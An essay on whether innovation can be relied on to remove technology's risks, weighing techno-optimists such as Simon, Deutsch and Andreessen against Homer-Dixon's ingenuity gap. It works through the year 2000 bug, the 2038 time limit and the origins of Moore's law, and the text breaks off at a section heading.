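# Whether innovation can be relied on to resolve the risks that technology creates

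## What it means to rely on innovation

Techno-optimism is the view that technology makes human life better and will continue to do so. One strand of it holds that new inventions will remove the dangers that technology itself creates. Many people expect engineers and scientists to end car crashes, river pollution from factories and global warming from power stations in this way, as they have removed other dangers. A government or company that expects a future invention to remove a danger has less reason to restrict, slow down or insure against the technology that causes it.

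Bruce Wallace, then editor of the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, described the popular form of belief in innovation in January 2014. People who see politics making no progress on climate change, poverty or care for the elderly, he wrote, look to technology for solutions. Wallace saw nothing wrong with this, since "Technology has come through before", but he warned against blind faith in technical solutions just because they are easier than changing how we live.

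In *Techno-optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defined a techno-optimist as someone who believes that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. He found strong forms of this view difficult to justify because it is extremely hard to anticipate how technologies will develop and what effects they will have. He defended only a modest version, which depends on human agency. His definition concerns the overall balance of good and bad, and a person can expect the good to prevail without relying on it, just as a homeowner who expects no fire this year still buys insurance.

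### Three readings of the claim

The claim that innovation will resolve a danger can mean at least three things. In its modest form, it means that innovation often helps. It can also mean that innovation eventually solves most problems. In its strong form, it means that people can count on innovation and so need no other precaution.

Hardly anyone disputes the modest reading, and a few examples establish it. Evidence for the eventual reading must count unsolved problems as well as solved ones. That reading is also hard to test because it has no deadline, so its defenders can always say that an unsolved problem will be solved later. The strong reading is a prediction about a particular danger, made before the solution exists, and it is the only one of the three that would justify dropping other precautions. People often argue for it with evidence that supports only the modest reading, such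 as a list of past successes.

### Devices, laws and institutions

The word "innovation" is a second source of confusion. It may cover devices only, or it may cover laws, markets and customs as well.

The broad sense has respectable defenders. Mercatus Center's *Is It “Techno-Chauvinist” and “Anti-Humanist” to Believe in the Transformative Potential of Technology?*, a commentary from a research centre that favours free markets, defines technology as the application of knowledge to a task. Its target is the charge of "techno-chauvinism", a term the commentary traces to Meredith Broussard of New York University for the belief that technology always beats a "people-based solution". If technology is applied knowledge, the commentary replies, the two kinds of solution are the same thing. (It also concedes that some evangelists go too far in suggesting that innovation can solve all the world's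 problems.)

On this definition a court, a treaty and a ban are all technologies, so even a moratorium on a dangerous machine would count as a success for technology. "Technology will solve it" then means little more than "if people solve it, they will do so by applying knowledge". Nobody could refute the claim in this sense or use it to choose between inventing something and holding something back.

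Restricting the word "innovation" to devices makes the claim more definite, but it leaves out what the claim's better defenders believe. One of them, the economist Julian Simon, held that progress depends on political and economic freedom, as quoted by the energy blog MasterResource. In *The Ingenuity Gap*, the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon (1995) separated technical ingenuity, or ideas that solve problems in the physical world, from social ingenuity, or ideas for building and reforming institutions. He argued that social ingenuity has to come first. Carnegie Endowment (2000) gives the example of the profit motive, which drives research only where markets work and property rights are enforced.

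A sense in between seems more useful. From here on, "remedy" means a device, method or practice that reduces the harm an earlier technology does. Many writers would call such a device a technological fix. Laws and institutions count as the means of getting remedies invented, paid for and used. When a remedy depends on parliament acting, relying on innovation partly means relying on parliament.

### Five conditions

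The strong reading rests on five premises, which its defenders seldom list:

1. A remedy is possible, and it does not create a risk as large as the one it removes.
2. Someone has reason to seek it.
3. It comes in time.
4. People adopt it widely.
5. Society can survive the harm that happens in the meanwhile.

Anyone who drops all other precautions is relying on all five conditions to hold. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the probability that all five would hold is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. Real conditions are not independent (a strong motive speeds up both discovery and adoption), so this figure only illustrates how quickly the overall probability falls when several likely steps must all succeed.

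The household fuse meets all five conditions. Electric lighting put wiring into the walls of houses, and an overloaded wire can grow hot enough to start a fire. A fuse is a thin piece of metal in the circuit that melts and cuts off the current when it gets too high. It adds almost no danger. Electricity companies, lamp makers and insurers all had reason to want fuses because they lost customers or money to fires. An electrician can install a fuse at the same time as the wiring. Building rules and trade habits put fuses, or the circuit breakers that replaced them, into most wired houses. Some fires still burned down buildings, but society survived them and kept learning to use electricity.

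Carbon monoxide alarms meet every condition for relying on innovation except adoption. A faulty fuel-burning heater can fill a room with carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that has no smell. A cheap alarm can detect the gas, manufacturers earn money by selling alarms, and a household can buy one before winter starts. These accidents kill some families but do not threaten a country's survival. However, a household gets no protection if it never buys an alarm or leaves a dead battery in it.

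In both examples, survival means that the society survives. That is the right standard for asking whether anyone remains to develop and use the remedy, but it doesn't account for the harm to individuals, such as the family with the faulty heater.

### The defenders' case

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), comes closest to stating the strong reading plainly. He holds that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology created it. Give technologists a real problem, he writes, and "we can invent technology that will solve it". He also counts the precautionary principle, "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the ideas he calls enemies, so he sees precautions other than innovation as harmful. This is because he believes that delaying a technology such as artificial intelligence will lead to deaths it would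 have prevented. That is a fair objection to treating caution as harmless, but it leaves open whether the harm is sometimes worth accepting.

He offers less evidence that technology can solve the problems it creates. His claim covers both these and natural problems, but the list that follows it consists of starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation, pandemics and poverty. He pairs each with a solution, such as electric lighting for darkness and vaccines for pandemics. These are old human troubles, not harms done by earlier technologies. Elsewhere he does discuss environmental damage, noting that carbon emissions per head in the United States are lower than they were a century ago and that the Soviet Union treated its environment far worse than the capitalist United States did. But total emissions warm the climate, and they can grow with the population even as emissions per head fall. The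 Soviet comparison is between two industrial countries, so it supports the importance of institutions at least as much as the importance of technology.

Andreessen also argues that people have a motive to solve problems because markets reward them for it. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the economic value it produces, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of fifty to one. But such a small share also weakens the motive to seek a remedy, because an inventor who expects to keep a fiftieth of the benefit may pass over many inventions that would be well worth their cost to everyone else.

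Simon explained the link between need and invention more carefully in *Resources and Population*, a March 1996 article for the American Physical Society's newspaper. He argued that growth in population and income raises demand for natural resources, which pushes up their prices. High prices and the chance of productive research lead people to search for new supplies and substitutes. Most fail, but some eventually succeed, and their discoveries leave humanity better off than if the shortage had never occurred. On this theory, people are a resource because each may contribute to the search. Simon cited long declines in the real prices of food and raw materials, which he took as the proper measure of scarcity.

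This argument is strong for raw materials. The price of copper rises before the copper runs out, so people have both notice of the shortage and a financial reason to address it. But much of the harm that technology does has no price. A factory owner whose smoke drifts over a town does not pay more as the damage grows unless a court or legislature requires it. Simon listed the fall in air and water pollution in rich countries over the previous forty years among his improving trends, but his theory of resource prices does not by itself explain that fall.

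Simon offered to bet a week's or a month's pay that any trend in material human welfare would improve, and he let the other party choose the trend, the country and the year. He could afford to lose such a bet, which is one reason he could sensibly make it. But he did not encourage complacency. MasterResource quotes him as agreeing with the doomsayers that the world "needs the best efforts of all humanity", and in the 1996 article he wrote that people who warn of real trouble are helpful.

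The physicist David Deutsch (2005) stated the idea in its most general form in a talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. He proposed carving two sentences in stone, "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". He argued that people can bring about any change the laws of nature allow, provided they know how. Even a cube of empty intergalactic space the size of the solar system, he said, contains about a million tons of matter, which is enough to build and power a station full of scientists, given the right knowledge. If people could use knowledge to make a home there, they could also do so on a polluted Earth.

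Deutsch also argued that no precaution can prevent a problem nobody has foreseen, so a civilisation must be able to repair damage as well as avoid it. He said that medicine would achieve very little prevention or cure if it gave up cures to concentrate on prevention. This is a sound argument against relying on precaution alone. He asked for problem-fixing, "not just problem avoidance", which leaves room for both.

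### The ingenuity gap

Homer-Dixon agreed that ideas are productive in their own right and that scarcity can prompt new ones. But he asked whether people can be clever enough "at the right times and places", and he answered by treating ingenuity as something with a supply and a demand.

In his 1995 article, the requirement is the minimum amount of ingenuity a society needs to keep its people as satisfied as they are now despite a scarcity. The supply is the amount that the economy and institutions deliver. Someone first has to produce a possible solution, and then others have to put it into practice. An ingenuity gap opens when the requirement outgrows the supply. The requirement also depends on how far ahead people look. A society that uses a renewable resource faster than it grows back can live off the remaining stock for a while, and during that time its need for new ideas appears small.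 If it wants to be as well off in fifty years, it may need to start working out a different way of living now.

Homer-Dixon argued that the supply of ingenuity can be restricted by market failure, friction between social groups, shortage of capital, and practical limits on what science can discover. His most distinctive claim is that a problem can weaken a society's ability to solve it. In his account, scarcity intensifies rivalry among interest groups and elite factions, which blocks the institutional reforms that technical solutions depend on. Simon argued that a worsening shortage raises the reward for solving it. Homer-Dixon agreed that this often happens, but thought that in some societies the effect of rivalry outweighs that of the greater reward.

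Homer-Dixon later widened the argument beyond poor countries and natural resources. In *Ingenuity Theory*, an address to the Royal Society of London, he reduced the optimists' position to the assertion that human beings, given the right incentives, are smart enough to solve any problem they might face. His own verdict on whether people can solve the problems they are now creating was "too often not". He argued that financial markets, power grids and computer networks have become faster and more tightly connected, so that a failure in one place spreads before its managers understand it. He saw no theoretical limit to scientific progress in the foreseeable future, but he worried about its pace.

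The theory's weak point is measurement. Homer-Dixon admitted in 1995 that he had no precise measure of ingenuity, and his definition counts the ideas a society applies to its problems regardless of their quality. This makes an ingenuity gap hard to identify before a society fails, and hard to distinguish from bad luck or bad government afterwards. He also left open for research whether the limits on the supply of ingenuity are large enough to produce gaps at all. The theory therefore does not refute the optimists, but it describes how remedies could be possible and badly wanted and still come late.

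### From "soluble" to "solved in time"

Deutsch's principle seems to be the best support anyone has offered for the condition that a remedy is possible, but it supports only part of that condition because it doesn't guarantee that a remedy will create less risk than it removes. His other maxim, that problems are inevitable, suggests that remedies will cause problems of their own. He would answer that those problems are soluble too. That may be true, but each one must also be solved in time.

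The step from possibility to timing is a larger one. Consider three statements about some danger:

- The laws of physics allow a remedy.
- People will find and use a remedy at some point.
- People will find and use a remedy before the danger does its worst.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it and does not follow from it. For example, a lost key can be found, but perhaps nobody will find it, or somebody will find it too late to catch the train.

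Deutsch's *The Principle of Optimism*, part of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, includes a time limit in the principle: either physics forbids removing an evil "in a given time with the available resources", or there is a way to do it. A problem that can be solved in a century may therefore be impossible to solve within a week. In the Oxford talk, Deutsch observed that nearly all the species and civilisations that have ever existed are gone. If every evil comes from insufficient knowledge, those civilisations were destroyed by problems that more knowledge could have solved. By his account, then, people have very often failed to solve soluble problems in time.

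Deutsch does not claim otherwise. By optimism he means a way of explaining failure, "not prophesying success". In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that "we won't start declining tomorrow". *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, by the science journalist John Horgan, records him separating two kinds of optimism, the proposition that evils come from a lack of attainable knowledge and his personal expectation that progress will continue. The argument from physics supports only the proposition.

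Deutsch would probably reply to a demand for dates that nobody can supply them, including pessimists, because predicting a discovery in detail would require having already made it. Since the future of a danger depends on discoveries, he thinks probability does not apply to the subject at all. For this reason he rejected the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of surviving this century. He illustrates his attitude with an old story in which a prisoner condemned to death wins a year's delay by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In a year the king may die, the horse may die, or the prisoner may think of something better. The prisoner cannot know today what idea will save him, so he should not plan as though none will come.

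The reply counts against confident pessimism, but also against confident reliance. To rely on something is to arrange one's affairs so that its failure would do harm, and to give up alternatives because one expects it to be there when needed. If nobody can say whether the knowledge will arrive by a given date, nobody has grounds for giving up the alternatives. Deutsch calls giving them up anyway "blind optimism", which he defines as proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen. He is equally critical of the precautionary principle, which he calls blind pessimism, and Andreessen agrees with him on that. But although Andreessen lists Deutsch among his patron saints, Deutsch's position does not support the strong reading.

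The prisoner was also already condemned to death, so he risked nothing by making the promise. A free man would be foolish to make the same bargain for a bag of gold. A society that already suffers from some harm may well be in the prisoner's position, and if so, it should do all it can to find a remedy. But a society deciding whether to take on a new danger is in the free man's position, because it can still refuse.

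Deutsch accepts something close to this in a concrete case. Patel asked him about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Deutsch was suspicious of any general halt, but he agreed that it would be reasonable in principle to suspend the work until researchers knew how to make the laboratories secure. He called this a problem of scheduling, meaning that people have to decide which knowledge they need first. Scheduling the protective research before the dangerous research removes the need to rely on finding a remedy later.

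Deutsch is less consistent about the long run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from a jar, where a black ball stands for a technology that destroys its inventors. Deutsch told Patel that every white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones left, because knowledge protects people. He granted that the next ball could still be black. But to say that the number of black balls is falling is to make a prediction about future risk, and it is hard to see how he can do that while holding that such risk can't be predicted.

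Perhaps he is too strict about forecasting. An insurer cannot say which houses will burn next year but can still set a sound premium, because there are thousands of similar houses and a long record of fires. Similarly, someone might forecast that familiar kinds of remedies will keep arriving at a familiar rate without knowing what they will be. Simon's wager was a forecast of that sort. Such a forecast is reliable only to the extent that the new danger resembles those in the record, and the record is also biased. Homer-Dixon (2000) complained in *The Ingenuity Gap* that Western triumphalists credit human agency for what may have been mainly good luck.

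## The year 2000 problem and the belief that computing corrects itself

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s recorded years with two digits, which would cause errors in 2000, but they expected owners to have replaced the machines and programs by then. Experience supported this forecast, since computers became cheaper and better every few years and owners kept buying new ones. But the forecast was wrong, and in the late 1990s organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs.

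The fault became known as the year 2000 problem, Y2K or the millennium bug. It is a useful test of relying on innovation because the date of the failure was known in advance and any competent programmer could describe the remedy. The doubt was about whether people would apply it in time.

### Two digits for the year

The habit of leaving the century out of dates is older than the computer and goes back to when offices kept records on punched cards. The most popular card had 80 columns, each holding about one character. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, said in an oral history for Columbia Engineering that omitting the century was a natural way to save space, and that many early databases copied the cards. A company with a million customers and five dates for each would save ten million characters by leaving out the "19", enough to fill 125,000 cards.

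Computer memory was expensive too. Alan Greenspan, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, wrote programs in the 1960s and 1970s. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes him telling Congress that he had been proud of saving space this way. "It never entered our minds", Greenspan said, that the programs would last more than a few years.

A program that stores only the last two digits of a year assumes that the first two are 19, so it reads 68 as 1968 and 00 as 1900. This is harmless while both dates in a calculation fall in the same century. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem gave the example of the seven years from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005. A faulty program could give the answer as 93 or -7, depending on how it was written.

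The committee did not explain how it got either number, but both are easy to derive. Subtracting 98 from 05 gives -93, and a program that drops the minus sign outputs 93. A program that subtracts 05 from 98 and then takes off 100 for the change of century gets -7. A bank would charge a borrower 93 years of interest if it used the first figure, and would owe the borrower money if it used the second.

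Programs that use two-digit years also sort and compare dates wrongly, because 00 comes before 99. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because that bulletin had the highest number and so counted as the latest. Some of these errors appeared long before 2000. According to Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's year 2000 work, the British retailer Marks & Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900.

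### Why new machines kept the old fault

Programmers expected the date problems to "solve themselves", in the Senate committee's words, as owners updated their equipment. Memory became cheap, which removed the original reason for storing years as two digits. But a new system usually had to exchange data with older ones, and sending four digits to a program built for two causes errors. Some programmers wrote conversions between the formats, but the extra work slowed the change.

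Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer who spent the 1990s warning about the problem, told Columbia Engineering that a bank could have more than 50,000 programs, with the output of one used as the input of another. Anyone who expanded the year to four digits in one program, he said, had to change the programs that fed it, then the programs that fed those, and eventually the software of outside suppliers. A company that replaced its computers one at a time therefore had a reason to keep two-digit years each time.

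The old code also lasted much longer than its programmers expected. Owners added to it in layers, so a system could look modern while its oldest parts still ran underneath. Often nobody understood those parts any more. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Staff had corrected private copies of the software without documenting the changes, and had then left.

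Even new products contained the fault. One version of the basic start-up software for personal computers, from 1994 and 1995, could not handle dates after 1999. It reset the clock to 1994, and no other program could override it. The computers' makers introduced this defect about five years before it would matter, when memory was already cheap.

Anderson (1999) recalls in *The Millennium Bug* that the British bank where he worked in 1986 was replacing its old mainframe and rebuilding its branch accounts on an American software package. His boss noticed that the new package used two-digit years. He warned that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the millennium and that ordinary current accounts would follow. Since installation would take until 1990, the bank would have at most four years' use of the system before it had to start removing it.

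The board had already approved the plan, and senior managers would not tolerate opposition. Anderson's boss resigned in February 1987, and the bank later spent a fortune on the repair he had predicted. Programmers had expected replacements like this one to remove the problem, but this one reintroduced it.

Nobody in the bank gained by supporting a repair. The Senate committee found the same reluctance more widely. Repairs were hard to justify to shareholders or taxpayers, they competed with new products and military operations for attention, and few managers wanted their names on an attempt that might fail. When de Jager raised the issue in 1978, his boss told him to relax because "somebody will fix it by then". That was a reasonable answer for one manager, who would probably have moved on by 2000, but if every manager gave it, the repairs would not get done.

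A British survey in May 1995 found that 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15 per cent of senior managers were, so most of the people who understood the danger could not authorise the spending to fix it. The survey also found that 8 per cent of organisations had carried out a full audit.

Auditors changed this by giving company directors a personal reason to act. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that, without proof that essential systems would work in 2000, auditors might be unable to approve their accounts. Governments publicized the problem, and the United States passed a law limiting companies' liability for information they shared in good faith. Greenspan (1999), in *Remarks by Chairman Alan Greenspan*, said that without publicity the repairs of the previous two years would surely have fallen short. The second of the five conditions, that someone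 has reason to seek a remedy, was therefore largely unmet for decades, until auditors and officials created that reason.

### The repair and 1 January 2000

Organisations had three main options. They could widen every year to four digits, which would last longest but took the most work. They could keep two digits and add a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. Programmers called this "windowing". Or they could buy a new system, which suppliers recommended partly because it earned them more.

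At this point innovation did help, much as Simon's theory of scarcity predicts. In 1996 repairs to business software cost one or two dollars per line of code, and experts expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above four dollars by 1998. Instead, the price fell to a few cents because companies developed tools that found and corrected the dates automatically. Organisations that had started late could then catch up. But customers were willing to pay for these tools only once the deadline was close.

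Nobody knows the total cost. In its final report, the Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) collected several estimates:

| Estimate by | What it covers | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | 8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about 100 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | 150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | 320 billion |
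| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | 500 billion |

Some of this money bought equipment that companies would have needed soon anyway, so the extra cost of the two-digit year was lower than these totals.

When the date changed, electricity, telephones and banks kept working, and the committee found hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption. Operators had shut down a lot of equipment for the night and put extra staff on duty. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) reports figures from a conference of programme managers later that January. Of the failures they counted, 80 per cent were insignificant, 16 per cent briefly interrupted a service and 4 per cent interrupted one significantly.

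Many of the faults were comic. A video shop in New York State, for example, billed a customer $91,250 for a film that appeared to be 100 years overdue. Other faults were more serious, such as one that left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, though this was caused by a faulty repair rather than the original bug.

In the worst case Thomas describes, a computer system used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and women who should have been classed as high-risk were told they needed no further tests. This error took longer to come to light than the others, and was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

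The official count of faults is almost certainly too low. Companies had no incentive to report a problem they could fix quietly, and 32 countries reported no incidents to the international coordination centre even though reliable news services had found many in those countries.

### Two readings of a quiet night

People who worked on the repairs generally believe they prevented a disaster. John Koskinen, who led the US government's effort, flew to New York that night to show that flying was safe. He told Uenuma (2019), in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, that he would not have taken the flight if nobody had done anything. The economist John Quiggin, however, argued in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money was wasted. He thought that, outside a few critical systems, organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them, an approach he called "fix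 on failure".

The repairers found real faults. The British Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to respond to an attack. A Swedish utility set the clocks in a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Visa found that a tenth of card machines rejected cards expiring after 1999. These tests show that some systems would have failed, but not how much damage the failures would have caused. A reactor that shuts down safely, for example, stops supplying power but does not melt down.

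Koskinen also argues that companies would not have spent $100 billion on a problem they did not think serious, and that the people who knew most spent most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the incentives would have led companies to spend heavily whether the danger was large or small. Quiggin points out that a manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for being right and a lot of blame for being wrong. A manager who recommended repairing everything ran almost no risk, because everyone would attribute a quiet New Year to the repairs. The threat of lawsuits, especially in the United States, also encouraged companies to make repairs.

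The best evidence for Quiggin's view comes from countries that did little. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and several Eastern European countries almost ignored the problem. British and American officials warned of trouble abroad, and some governments planned to withdraw embassy staff, but none of these countries suffered serious failures. Before the date, Anderson had noticed that large British companies were spending nine-figure sums while similar firms with similar equipment in South Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing, and he wrote that they could not both be right.

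Defenders of the repair reply that these countries were better prepared than they looked. According to Umpleby, when the Italian government's coordinator asked the main utilities about their progress, they said they had already fixed the problem. Multinational companies had worked with them without telling the government. Figures that Thomas quotes from the international coordination centre also suggest that Italy had worked on the problem. It spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, against $195 in the United States. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how much a country relied on digital systems. Power stations in Russia and Ukraine did have faulty automatic controls, but staff ran the stations by hand.

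Countries that started late also benefited from corrected software and cheap tools that others had paid for. Quiggin answers that if starting late worked for Italy, Australia should have done the same. That is a fair point about any one country, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to find the faults and pay for the tools first. His stronger reply is that many experts had said engineers needed to check huge numbers of separate devices one by one, which countries that started late could hardly have done.

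The sceptics were largely right about embedded chips, the small computers inside machines such as lifts and pumps. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent. The food company Kraft had tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10 per cent used dates. Only 4 per cent of those, or three or four controllers, had a problem with the year 2000. Kraft still treated them as critical, because a fault could leave food undercooked.

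Anderson found something similar when he helped survey the University of Cambridge, whose hundred-odd departments and colleges resemble small and medium-sized businesses. None of the faults would have seriously harmed the university's work even if staff had ignored them until January. Three weeks before the date, he concluded that a small business owner who had done nothing had probably acted rationally. But some of the university's expensive equipment, including its medical scanners, would have failed without corrections from the manufacturers, who would otherwise have faced lawsuits. Users could safely do nothing partly because suppliers had already made corrections.

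The repair was most likely necessary for large systems that depended on dates, such as payment networks and benefit offices, and excessive for much of the rest. The two sides are closer than their language suggests, because Quiggin exempts critical systems from fix on failure and Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. No one knows how much of the spending was wasted. Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question and that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

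Neither reading supports the programmers' original forecast. If the repairs prevented a disaster, people made them by working to a deadline, long after ordinary replacement had failed to remove the fault. If the danger was small, society was safe because its machines happened to depend little on the date. Some owners did replace faulty systems in time, but many did so because the deadline forced them to, so those faults did not disappear by themselves.

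### The clock that runs out in 2038

A similar limit lies ahead. Many computers measure time by counting the seconds since the start of 1970, a convention from the Unix operating system. Older systems store the count in 32 binary digits, or bits. One bit shows whether the number is positive or negative, leaving 31 for its size, so the largest count is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647 seconds.

Dividing the maximum count by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 24,855 days, with 11,647 seconds left over. The 68 years from 1970 to 2037 contain 24,837 days, including 17 leap days, so the count runs out 18 days after 1 January 2038. The remaining seconds make 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds, so the last moment such a clock can record is 03:14:07 universal time on 19 January 2038. One second later the number typically wraps round to its most negative value, which represents a date in December 1901.

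Programs that calculate future dates reach the limit earlier. A bank that used 32-bit time to calculate the final payment on a 30-year mortgage would have had problems from January 2008. The remedy is to use 64 bits, which postpones the limit by about 292 billion years.

The Senate committee did not expect 2038 to cause widespread problems. It reasoned that the two-digit year had been a general habit among programmers, whereas the 2038 date was a limitation of particular software, and that the publicity around 2000 had made specialists alert to such dates. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* is also reassuring, arguing that most of the affected systems will have been replaced long before 2038. Programmers in the 1960s also assumed that their systems would be replaced in time, although this time work on the fault started earlier and the people responsible know about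 it.

Most desktop computers, servers and phones now use 64-bit time. The harder cases are 32-bit machines, many of them inside industrial equipment. The developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, completed basic support for 64-bit time on these machines in 2020. Debian, a major Linux distribution, moved nearly all of its remaining 32-bit versions to 64-bit time in its August 2025 release. It left out the version for old Intel-type PCs because people use that version largely to run old programs, which expect the old time format. The need for compatibility had also kept the two-digit year in use.

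Equipment already in use is a bigger worry than new software. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that certain consoles for monitoring fuel tanks could not handle dates beyond the limit, and that an attacker could exploit this by changing the clock. An embedded-systems programmer who commented on Quiggin's retrospective was already converting his devices. Some would get 64-bit time, but for others he planned to use the sign bit to store a larger positive number, which only delays the failure until 2106, when he expected to be dead.

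A factory controller installed in 2026 with a working life of fifteen years will still be running in 2038. If it uses 32-bit time, replacement on the normal schedule will come three years too late.

Some of the repairs made for 2000 will also expire. Windowing works only until the year reaches the end of the range the programmer chose, and Thomas warned in 2017 that no one knew how many such systems remained. According to The Conversation, some will treat 2051 as 1951. Two connected systems with different ranges may assign the same two-digit year to different centuries even sooner.

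### Faster machines and the software on them

The belief that computing corrects itself owed much to hardware, where chips improved at a rate no other industry matched. In his 1986 paper "No Silver Bullet", the American computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that software would not improve in the same way. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

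Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into two kinds. "Accidental" difficulties come from the tools, such as a slow machine or an awkward programming language, and better tools can remove them. "Essential" difficulties come from the task itself, which requires working out exactly what the program must do and making it fit the institutions and other systems around it. If accidental difficulties took up half the effort, removing all of them would only double productivity. For a tenfold gain, they would have to take up at least nine tenths of the effort, and Brooks believed that earlier inventions had already removed too many of them for that.

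He also observed that successful software outlives the machine it was first written for, as programs with two-digit years did. Finding and changing dates is unusually mechanical work, so the fall in the cost of date repairs, from a dollar or more to a few cents per line, is not a clear counterexample to his argument. The tools were far less helpful to companies in discovering which programs they owned or agreeing on a date format with their suppliers.

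In "A Plea for Lean Software" (1995), the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth argued that programs were growing fast enough to cancel out much of the gain from better hardware. He noted that a text editor had needed only 8,000 bytes of memory about 25 years earlier, while current editors needed a hundred times as much. He blamed customers who could not tell essential features from optional ones, and suppliers who added features to sell new versions without enough time for careful design.

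Wirth's comparison is a little unfair, since users got something for the extra memory and a large program is not necessarily faulty. But somebody may have to understand and repair every additional line. Cheap memory removed the reason for writing 99 instead of 1999, but it also made room for far more code that could still use two-digit years.

AI systems have made code much cheaper to produce. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study by Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University first released in November 2025, compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code also became more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checking tools, and these effects lasted. The study found that they were a major reason for the later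 slowdown.

AI tools have improved much since then, so the size of these effects may have changed. Better tools could also do the tedious searching that made the year 2000 repair so expensive. However, a company still has to decide to look for old faults and pay for the work, and AI does not make that decision more attractive to a manager who expects to leave before the fault matters.

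## What Moore's law predicted and what it did not

Computer chips are the best-known case of a technology that improved on schedule. For about half a century, the number of components on a chip doubled every year or two, and companies that planned around this growth usually did well. Whether this record is a reason to expect remedies for the risks that technology creates to arrive on schedule too depends on what Gordon Moore forecast and why his forecast came true.

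### The cheapest chip of 1975

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer forms many electronic components at once instead of wiring separate ones together. The most important components are transistors, which switch current on and off. In 1965 most chips went into expensive machines such as missiles. Moore, who directed research at the American manufacturer Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to persuade customers that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics.

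*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) began with cost. A manufacturer pays roughly the same to make and package a small piece of silicon whether it holds ten components or twenty, so adding components at first makes each one cheaper. But a single defect can ruin a chip, and more components leave more places where a defect does damage, so the yield, or share of chips that work, falls. Beyond some point the manufacturer throws away so many chips that the cost per component rises again. A graph of cost per component against the number of components is therefore U-shaped, with the most economical chip at the bottom.

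A simple model, which is not Moore's own, shows how the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component changes as manufacturing improves. Suppose a chip costs C to make, holds n components and works with probability e^(−n/m), where m is larger when the factory produces fewer defects. The cost per working component is (C/n) × e^(n/m), which is lowest when n equals m. If C is $10 and m is 50, a component costs $1.22 on a chip with 10 components, 54 cents on a chip with 50 and $2.73 on a chip with 200. If engineers then halve the chance that any one component is faulty, m rises to 100, and the lowest cost per component falls to 27 cents, on a chip with 100 components.

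In 1965, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. Moore expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, he based this on five data points from 1959 to 1964. They showed the number roughly doubling every year, and he extended that trend for ten more years.

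The journalist Tom Halfhill complained in Microprocessor Report (2004) that these numbers are inconsistent. Fifty doubled ten times is 51,200, and 50 doubled five times is 1,600. Moore probably read the larger figure off his graph. A line that starts with a single transistor in 1959 and doubles every year reaches 64 in 1965, and 64 doubled ten times is 65,536. The figure for 1970 fits neither calculation, since the same line gives 2,048 for that year. Moore later said in the Scientific American interview *Gordon E. Moore* that he had extrapolated from about 60 components to about 64,000, and that precision had not mattered to his argument.

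Moore checked that a chip with 65,000 transistors was physically possible. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 250,000 in a square inch, so the chip would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He also saw no fundamental obstacle to a yield of 100 per cent. Manufacturers had not raised yields further because packaging cost them far more than silicon, and he thought "only the engineering effort" was missing. Moore expected manufacturers to earn money by making the chip, whereas nobody stood to profit from correcting two-digit years early.

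### From 12 months to 24

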